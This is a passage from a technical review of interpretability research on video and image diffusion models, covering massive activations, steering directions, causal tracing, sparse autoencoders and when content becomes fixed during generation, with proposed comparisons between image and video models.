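The selected tokens $i$ are the whole first latent frame and, in the small Wan model, the first and last 8% of every latent frame in reading order, which is roughly the top and bottom two and a half rows each. With $\alpha = 2.5$ and a peak of 45.4, STAS sets one entry of each selected token to about 114 or −114, whatever its value was before. It does this in block 9 for the first 20 steps, in both guidance runs. This changes a fifth of the tokens, but only one in 7,680 of the values in the residual stream at that point, and needs no extra pass through the network.

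Multiplying each token's own value instead worked less well. The team thinks this is because many first-frame and border tokens start with small values, which stay small after multiplication, whereas STAS brings them all to the same level. The reference comes from whichever dimension the experimenter changes, which confirms that the earlier control with a random dimension changed the activations far less.

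| Model | $\alpha$ | VBench overall, before | After | Motion score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 (1.3 billion) | 2.5 | 81.39 | 81.76 | 45.15 | 43.64 |
| Wan 2.2 (5 billion) | 2.0 | 81.74 | 81.93 | 39.32 | 38.24 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 1.2 | 79.34 | 79.61 | 48.71 | 45.85 |
| LTX-2 | 1.2 | 80.26 | 80.37 | 51.74 | 51.63 |

The overall gains are consistent but small. In the small Wan model, most individual scores moved by less than one point. The main exception is the score for spatial relationships (such as whether one object is to the left of another), which rose from 73.63 to 78.38. It isn't obvious why damping the edges of the frame would improve this score.

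Measured motion fell in all four models. Cheng and colleagues argue that the motion score counts some errors as movement. In one baseline clip, a tennis racket disappears and later returns with a second, green racket. With STAS, one racket stays throughout, and the clip is no longer scored as dynamic. This explains the change in one clip, but weaker updates might also reduce real movement, and a stiller clip tends to score higher on consistency. Tracking known objects, as Kneifl and colleagues did with the ball, would distinguish a loss of real movement from a reduction in errors.

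Extending the damping to all tokens gave poor results, so damping more tokens isn't always better. Damping an equal number of interior tokens would be the natural control for the claim that the start and the borders are special.

### Regulation or content

Because of normalisation, changing dimension 1188 alters how much later layers add to a token, so it could affect motion, layout and texture at once. An experimenter who measured only a ball's path might wrongly conclude that the dimension encodes the path. A large effect on the clip shows that the network depends on a component, but that component may regulate the computation without representing anything in the scene.

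The same error can occur when ablating the layer that produces a very large activation. Suppose a feed-forward layer writes most of the value in dimension 1188. Ablating that layer would change the scale of everything downstream, so the layer would look essential for almost any property. A quick check is to ablate the layer but restore dimension 1188 to its baseline value. If the clip recovers, the layer mattered because it helped regulate the scale of later activations.

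Two studies of image models support the regulatory reading. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) found that the massive values in Stable Diffusion 3 changed very little across 1,000 prompts. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) found that the largest dimension varies much less between tokens, relative to its mean, than the 10th and 20th largest do. That dimension therefore carries little information about what is at a given place in the image.

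In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) argue that massive activations do carry content. They used the 12 dimensions with the largest average values in the image model FLUX.2-klein to divide the tokens into two groups. At the best layer, the overlap between one group and the picture's main subject scored about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Using the 12 smallest dimensions gave a score of about 0.2. The team also copied the large dimensions from a run with one prompt into a run with another, which moved the picture toward the first prompt.

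Their definition is much looser than Cheng and colleagues', though. A set of 12 can include dimensions like the 10th largest, which the correspondence study counts as ordinary and which vary more from place to place. The transplant also copied large dimensions in the text tokens, which may have carried some of the first prompt's content. Repeating the transplant with only the one or two largest dimensions of the image tokens would be a fairer test of whether massive activations carry content.

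Activations that regulate the network can also reflect the video's content. If a network damped background tokens more than the subject's tokens, a map of the damping would outline the subject. In Wan, many border tokens have only weak values, so position doesn't fully determine where the massive values occur. The remaining variation might depend on the scene.

### Possible distortion of noise and steering

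Massive activations could also distort experiments that don't study them. Esmati and colleagues scaled their noise to the standard deviation of each token's entries, which one massive entry can inflate. In the estimate for Wan, it raises the standard deviation from 0.78 to 1.40. At a strength of 0.5, the noise added to ordinary entries would then rise from 0.39 to 0.70, or from 50% to 90% of their size, while the massive entry would hardly change.

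Esmati and colleagues didn't measure massive activations, so this is based on arithmetic rather than an experiment. If the massive value is about equally large in every block, it makes the noise stronger throughout but doesn't change the ranking of blocks. If it grows with depth, later blocks received relatively more noise, and the peak they found in the early blocks would be more impressive than it looks. Computing the standard deviation without dimension 1188 would remove the problem.

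The massive dimension could dominate a safety or speed direction found by subtracting averages, because a chance difference of 2% in a value of 45 is 0.9, more than the average peak of an ordinary dimension. Adding that direction to every token would then change the damping across the whole clip.

Kneifl and colleagues suspected that massive activations interfered with the uniform push, but didn't test this. A massive entry can make a rotation turn the ordinary entries much further than its setting implies. Suppose the push turns a whole token by 25° toward a perpendicular vector of the same length that is zero in the massive dimension. With the sizes estimated above, the ordinary entries turn by about 40°.

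However, the successful push, which had a separate direction for each token, used the same rotation. Massive activations alone therefore can't explain why only the uniform version failed. The small number of tokens around the ball is the better-supported reason. Rotating only the ordinary dimensions would show whether the massive ones contributed. Kneifl and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, which Cheng and colleagues didn't profile, so that test would first require identifying which of the model's 5,120 dimensions are massive.

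## How the findings compare with image models

Many of the methods in video research come from earlier experiments on image generators. Most early image work used U-Nets, while recent video work mostly uses transformers, so differences between the two sets of results may be due to the architecture rather than to video.

### Directions in the U-Net bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for editing directions at the bottleneck of image U-Nets, where the feature maps are smallest. Researchers call the bottleneck activations from all denoising steps *h-space*. The models took no prompts, and each generated one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches. For each attribute, the team kept the diffusion model frozen and trained a small network to produce a shift $\Delta h$ in these activations, using CLIP to measure whether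 the picture had moved, for example, from "face" toward "smiling face".

The method applies this shift to only one part of each denoising step. A DDIM step adds two terms:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}} \;+\; \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $t$ counts down as noise becomes picture, and $a_t$ rises toward 1 as the noise disappears. The fraction is the predicted finished picture, and the last term adds some noise back. Changing $\epsilon$ moves the two terms in opposite directions. With $a_t = 0.50$ and $a_{t-1} = 0.51$, raising $\epsilon$ by 1 lowers the first term by 0.714 and raises the second by 0.700, so the latent moves by 0.014. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the shifted activations only in the predicted picture, which makes the change about 50 times larger in this example.

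The cancellation is only a limited obstacle because it leaves the ordinary effect of each short step, and these effects add up over the run. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, applied their shifts to both terms and could still edit pictures, although shifting only one term gave stronger edits. Steering in video models also changes the whole prediction, so Haas and colleagues' results are the better comparison.

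Kwon and colleagues report that one shift has the same effect on different pictures, that scaling the shift scales the attribute, and that shifts for several attributes can be added together. The shift for an attribute is also roughly the same at every denoising step. Their most convincing example of linearity is a smile direction that they trained only to add smiles. Reversing it gradually changed the expression in the opposite direction.

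Haas and colleagues found directions without using text, by applying principal component analysis to the bottleneck activations of generated faces. Several of the main components corresponded to pose, gender, age or smiling. Random directions of equal length barely changed the picture, and longer ones degraded it. But in TokenDial, some random vectors acted as rough sliders for attributes such as age. This may be because TokenDial adds the same vector to every token, which could shift the whole scene consistently, whereas a random direction over an entire feature map pushes each position a different way. The rolling-ball experiment by Kneifl and colleagues had no control with random directions.

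H-space may be linear partly because of the training pictures. Standard face datasets are cropped so that the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. As a result, a fixed shift at the mouth's position affects the mouth in every picture. A dancer who could be anywhere in a video frame would be a much harder test. Researchers still edit pictures through h-space, for example in *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), but a transformer such as Wan has no equivalent place to intervene.

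In another experiment, Haas and colleagues swapped all the bottleneck activations between two runs while leaving each run's noise unchanged. This swapped high-level features such as gender but left the backgrounds in place, because the U-Net's skip connections let the background reach the output without passing through the bottleneck. In Wan, the residual stream has the same width at every block and carries everything, so no block separates the subject from the background in this way. The separation in h-space is therefore a property of U-Nets rather than of image generation.

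### Tracing where the prompt takes effect

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing, a method used on language models, to Stable Diffusion. They added noise to the embedding of a phrase in the prompt, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture lost that style. They then copied one layer's activations from the intact run into the damaged run at every denoising step. If the picture matched the prompt again, they counted the layer as causal.

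Causal layers were spread across the U-Net's 70 layers, with a different set for each attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle block restored actions. Other cross-attention layers had little effect, which is surprising because the prompt enters the U-Net through them. In the text encoder, restoring a single place was enough to recover all four attributes.

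Newer models gave different results. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 5% of layers were causal in SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. In another model, DeepFloyd, no U-Net layer had a strong effect. Neither model had the single causal location in the text encoder found in earlier models.

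The 2024 paper then introduces a different test, LocoGen. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the artist's name, while the other layers receive the full prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt for two layers was enough to remove a style. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three layers controlled style and five others controlled objects.

Cross-attention looked unimportant in causal tracing but decisive when LocoGen was used to remove a style. The two results are compatible because causal tracing tests whether restoring one layer is sufficient to recover a style, while removing a style with LocoGen tests whether a group of layers is necessary to produce it. If a style needs the artist's name in two layers, restoring only one of them won't recover the style, but withholding the name from both will remove it.

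Tracing can also exaggerate the importance of some layers. The two runs drift apart after the first step, so copying a layer also copies part of the intact picture. This probably makes convolution and self-attention layers look more important than they are, because they carry a lot of picture content. Patching between two passes on the same latent would avoid the problem.

The control layers LocoGen finds are only partly stable across models. OpenJourney, a fine-tuned model, has the same control layers as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the architecture determines them. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so OpenJourney could have inherited these layers. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a better test because it has a similar U-Net but was trained separately. It has the same control layer for style but different ones for objects and facts. Ha and colleagues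 similarly found that the heads that specialised in a video model varied between training runs.

Which layers control a feature can also depend on the prompt. In DeepFloyd, one group of layers controlled who appeared as the British monarch and another controlled who appeared as the US president. Prakash and colleagues trained an edit to add spectacles in SDXL-Turbo. It worked in the early part of the U-Net for Simba, but worked best in the late part for Jack Sparrow. An experiment on one falling basketball could easily miss this variation.

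For motion, the closest equivalent to LocoGen is an experiment in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) that neutralised the words for a motion in cross-attention and measured how much the motion weakened. The reduction was 1.53 points for "push", 0.72 for "kick" and 0.42 for "slap", while "punch" hardly changed. Cross-attention therefore carries some motions more than others. The punching motion may remain because the rest of the prompt implies it, or because the model has already encoded it in other tokens.

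### Sparse autoencoders

A probe or an averaged difference starts from a property that the experimenter has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, called features, and describes each activation $h$ with only a few of them:

$$z = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The function $\phi$ sets most of the numbers in $z$ to zero, and training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. For example, the activation (3, 4) can be written as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8). A sparse autoencoder would tend to use the second description if that combination occurs often. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction for steering, and subtracting $z_i d_i$ removes feature $i$ where it is active.

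In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two image transformers that generate a picture in one step. They described each feature by averaging the SigLIP 2 embeddings of the 64 image patches that activated it most. SigLIP 2 is a network that compares pictures with text, so a user can type "red dress" to find the feature whose patches match best. Subtracting the embedding of "dress" from the query gave better results, because it stopped the search from favouring features for dresses of any colour.

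The team added the chosen direction only to tokens in the target region:

$$h' = h + \rho\,R\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

where $R$ is the typical length of a token's activation at that block and step. With this scaling, $\rho = 0.2$ always means a push of a fifth of the typical length. Comparisons between blocks in the video studies would be easier to interpret if they used the same scaling.

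On 1,000 editing tasks, single features from the best dictionary achieved up to 86% of the gain from a direction computed by comparing the source run with a run on the desired prompt. The average over 15 dictionaries was 69% to 82%, depending on the model. The result also held when the team reused the dictionaries on a multi-step generator from the same family.

To get these figures, the team tried several values of the strength $\rho$ on each task and reported the one with the highest score. Selecting the best result this way might make even an irrelevant direction look slightly helpful. The full direction had the same advantage, which makes the percentages fairer than the raw gains, but the benchmark doesn't include random features as a control.

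D-Scope also shows that accurate reconstruction can be a poor measure of an autoencoder's quality. One autoencoder reproduced 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. A few very large activation dimensions could cause this, because reproducing them alone would account for most of the variance. If so, researchers would need to check whether dimension 1188 inflates the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders for Wan before trusting those scores.

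In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two video generators, CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo, to remove nudity or the faces of particular celebrities. They assigned each concept its own group of features and trained the group to activate where cross-attention placed that concept. The features therefore don't show which concepts the model separates by itself. For five celebrities, an average of 76% of a feature's activation came from the assigned person, compared with 37% for a standard sparse autoencoder and 20% if features responded to all five equally.

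The most informative result is a comparison of three ways to use the features in HunyuanVideo. SSIM measures similarity to the unmodified clip.

| Intervention | Nudity rate | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.13 | – |
| Subtract the concept's features | 51.30 | 62.31 |
| Zero all activations in the marked region | 6.56 | 53.51 |
| Change the guidance in the marked region | 7.13 | 65.69 |

Subtracting the features removed only about a quarter of the nudity, even though it altered the clip slightly more than the final method did. A weak intervention therefore doesn't fully explain the result. Later blocks and steps may restore the concept from the prompt, or the features may capture only part of the concept.

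The final method leaves the activations alone. It uses the features to find where the concept is and changes the predicted noise there:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(c_{\text{pos}}) - s\,\big[\epsilon(c_{\text{pos}}) - \epsilon(c_{\text{neg}})\big]\odot M$$

Here $M$ is 1 in the marked region and 0 elsewhere, $c_{\text{pos}}$ is the original prompt and $c_{\text{neg}}$ is a safe alternative. If $s = 1$, the marked region gets the safe prompt's prediction and the rest of the clip keeps the original one. The low nudity rate therefore shows that the features locate nudity well, much as some attention heads trace a basketball's path without controlling it. Using the original cross-attention masks in the same formula would show how much the autoencoder adds.

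The experiment also doesn't test motion. The autoencoder processes each latent frame separately, and both tasks concern what is in the picture. Other studies, including *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026), have applied sparse autoencoders across time, but to video encoders. For image generators, *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes features that record what changes between denoising steps, but leaves their causal role open. A natural next experiment would be to train features on several latent frames of a video generator and check whether subtracting a feature stops a particular movement.

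### When the content becomes fixed

Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, changed the prompt partway through generating an image. They might switch from "a realistic photo of a person" to "an old person", then use a vision-language model to check whether the finished image shows someone old. If the switch comes too late, the new word has no effect. The method changes the prompt rather than the activations, so it shows when the content becomes fixed but not which layers fix it.

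Across about 800 descriptions and five models, style, weather, season and time of day became fixed early, age and gender around the middle, and accessories later. In SD 3.5, adding an accessory still worked half the time with 53% of the run left. In SDXL, the change was possible until 41% was left. Unusual combinations also had to be introduced earlier. For example, adding a horse to a living room late in the run was harder than adding a cat.

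Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, read the content from activations instead. They trained a language model to take activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and answer questions about the finished picture, such as "What color is the capital letter A?" The training set had about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 activation samples. They trained separate decoders for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28.

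At step 6, the decoder already answered questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint fairly well. Accuracy on textures, clothing and colours improved much more in later steps. Accuracy stayed low when the decoder received no activations or those from a different picture, so it wasn't relying on the question alone.

The decoder also outperformed a vision-language model that saw the forecast picture at the same step. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that is hard to recover from the forecast. That may be true, but their decoder had trained extensively on this task and the comparison model hadn't. The activations also contain information from the prompt, which the comparison model didn't receive. Training the comparison model on blurry forecasts paired with their prompts would make the test fairer.

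The two studies agree about layout and detail but appear to disagree about colour, which Görgün and colleagues list among the properties fixed early. But the studies test colour differently. Adding a colour to the prompt might change a large part of the picture, whereas many of the decoder's questions concern details absent from the prompt. The decoder may also fail to detect a colour that is already fixed.

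Yamamoto and colleagues then used the decoder to find important components. They generated pictures from pairs of prompts that differed in one attribute, such as the color of a door. For each of 1,375 components, they estimated how much swapping its output would change the decoder's answer. Their method, a variant of attribution patching, averages the gradient over 32 points between the two inputs. This reduces the error from relying on a single gradient when the gradient varies between those inputs.

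Swapping the top four components at every denoising step changed the attribute in 56% of cases, and swapping the top 32 did so in 86%. The figures for randomly chosen components were 7.5% and 12.5%. So about 2% of the components were usually enough to control the attribute. These swaps have the same weakness as causal tracing, and the edited pictures did become more like the other picture as a whole.

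The team also steered the model through the decoder, but by training small additions to its weights rather than changing activations. They compared methods at equal amounts of change to the picture. At the strictest limit on that change, their method succeeded in 41% of cases, compared with 17% for an earlier slider method. Few video steering results include such a comparison, so it is often unclear whether one method is more precise than another or just stronger.

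### What carries over to video

Layout appears before detail in both image and video models. In video models, maze routes become readable within the first few denoising steps, and Chefer and colleagues found that coarse motion settles before appearance. This similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Differences that cover more of the latent stand out from the noise sooner, so any good denoiser should settle the layout first.

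Directions that steer a model's output also appear in both image and video models. Image models have directions for smiles and colour, and video models have directions for safety and for which way a ball rolls. For directions that describe what is in a picture, the evidence from image models is stronger because Haas and colleagues compared their directions with random ones. Neither the image results nor the rolling-ball result shows that a single direction can set a quantity such as speed.

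In both image and video models, influence is spread unevenly over several layers. Yamamoto and colleagues found that feed-forward networks in the first few blocks of an image model, especially block 0, scored highly for every attribute and denoising step they tested. Esmati and colleagues found that noise in Wan's early blocks did the most damage to physical plausibility. A still-image model doesn't have to generate plausible motion, so its dependence on early blocks must have another cause. This makes it more likely that much of Wan's sensitivity to noise in those blocks isn't specific to motion either.

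### What time adds

Video models have mechanisms that connect frames, and perturbing them can cause a loss of motion that has no equivalent in image models. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* reports that suppressing the temporal part of the position encoding made clips nearly static and removed even camera movement. Making temporal attention uniform in AnimateDiff had a similar effect.

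Motion is also hard to separate from appearance. An image edit can change a dress from blue to red without changing its shape, but a running dog needs different leg positions in every frame. Liu and colleagues found that changing AnimateDiff's temporal maps affected picture quality as well as movement. Even a perfect motion edit will therefore often change individual frames, so a low similarity score against the original clip doesn't always mean the edit damaged the video.

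A photograph can show where a ball is, but not how fast it is moving or how gravity curves its path. Kneifl and colleagues therefore had to read speed and gravity from activations that combine information across frames. For the same reason, a sparse autoencoder that processes one frame at a time could recover speed only if the video model had already encoded it in that frame's tokens.

Compression over time makes it harder to target a particular moment, since most latent frames in Wan represent four video frames. *Frame Guidance* (2025) reports that replacing a single video frame with black mainly changes the nearby latent frames, even when the clip plays 16 times faster. Changes in the autoencoder therefore stay fairly local in time, though the transformer can still spread them across the whole clip.

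The first latent frame is also an exception, because it covers only one video frame and, as Cheng and colleagues found, has unusually large massive activations. Averages over latent frames would be easier to interpret if experimenters reported the first frame separately.

Video experiments also take more compute. Yamamoto and colleagues give about 1,024 tokens as typical for a high-resolution image transformer, while a default clip in the small Wan model has 32,760. That is 32 times as many tokens and about 1,000 times as many token pairs in self-attention. Partly for this reason, many video results come from a few prompts or a few hundred clips, while the natural-language decoder had half a million activation samples. When an effect appears in an image study but not in a video study, the video study may have been too small to detect it.

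### Video or architecture?

The image and video models differ in several ways, including architecture, training objective, text encoder and size. A few existing results help separate the effects of these differences. Görgün and colleagues found that content became fixed earlier in SD 3.5 and FLUX, which use rectified flow (a form of flow matching), than in three image models that use older diffusion training. One of those three, PixArt-alpha, is a transformer, which suggests that the training objective affects timing more than the choice between a U-Net and a transformer does.

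The evidence is limited because PixArt-alpha is the only model in the set that combines a transformer with the older training method. The noise level at a given point in the run also differs between models. Plotting the same curves against the signal-to-noise ratio would show whether the models settle content at different noise levels or just follow different noise schedules. Wan settles content early, but it also uses flow matching, so without that comparison its result is weak evidence that video models settle content earlier than image models.

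Massive activations seem to come from transformers rather than from video, although their peak in the first latent frame is specific to video. Turri and colleagues found massive activations in five image transformers. When they set the largest dimensions to zero at every layer and step, picture quality collapsed, while zeroing an equal number of the smallest had little effect. The comparison is uneven, because removing a value near zero changes little, but it shows that image models also depend on a few large dimensions.

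Transformers may also have their own kind of bottleneck, in the vector that specifies what the network should generate. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* that these vectors pointed in almost the same direction for different image classes, with a similarity above 99%. Most of the information was in a few dimensions, and the team could remove up to two-thirds of the vector without much loss of quality. This finding is distinct from the h-space one, although both involve a narrow representation, because h-space holds activations computed from the picture itself.

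*EraseSAE* tested its method on the image model Flux.1 as well as on the two video generators. The method reduced explicit detections in images from 605 to 160. This result can't show whether features have stronger or weaker effects in video than in images, because the models come from different families and the image test used only the final guidance method on a different set of prompts.

The decisive comparison would apply the same perturbation to an image model and a video model from the same family. Stable Diffusion and AnimateDiff already form such a pair, because AnimateDiff contains Stable Diffusion's image layers. Wan can also serve as its own image model by generating a single latent frame, which has 1,560 tokens instead of the 32,760 in a video.

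| Architecture | Still picture | Clip |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Stable Diffusion | AnimateDiff with the same image layers |
| Transformer | Wan with one latent frame | Wan with 21 latent frames |

An experimenter could start with a property that both images and videos have, such as whether a ball is red or blue. At one denoising step, they would run the network on the same latent with a red-ball prompt and a blue-ball prompt, then patch activations between the two passes one layer at a time. They would measure the share of layers where patching turns a red ball blue, keeping the change in the predicted output equal across models.

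Suppose 10% of layers change the colour when perturbed in Stable Diffusion and 12% in AnimateDiff, while in Wan 40% do for a still and 42% for a clip. The architecture or the training objective would then explain most of the difference, and time very little. Time would be the better explanation if the figures were instead 10% for Stable Diffusion, 40% for AnimateDiff, 12% for a Wan still and 42% for a Wan clip. Adding a transformer with the older diffusion training, such as PixArt-alpha, would help separate the effect of architecture from that of the training objective.

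Wan could behave unusually when generating a single frame if it was trained on few stills, so the comparison would mean little unless those frames were of normal quality. The experimenter could then repeat the patching in the two video models with a ball that rolls left or right. If the layers that control direction also control colour, motion may use the same computations as appearance. If the layers are different, and the difference holds across prompts and seeds, the video models probably have computations for motion that their still-image counterparts don't need.
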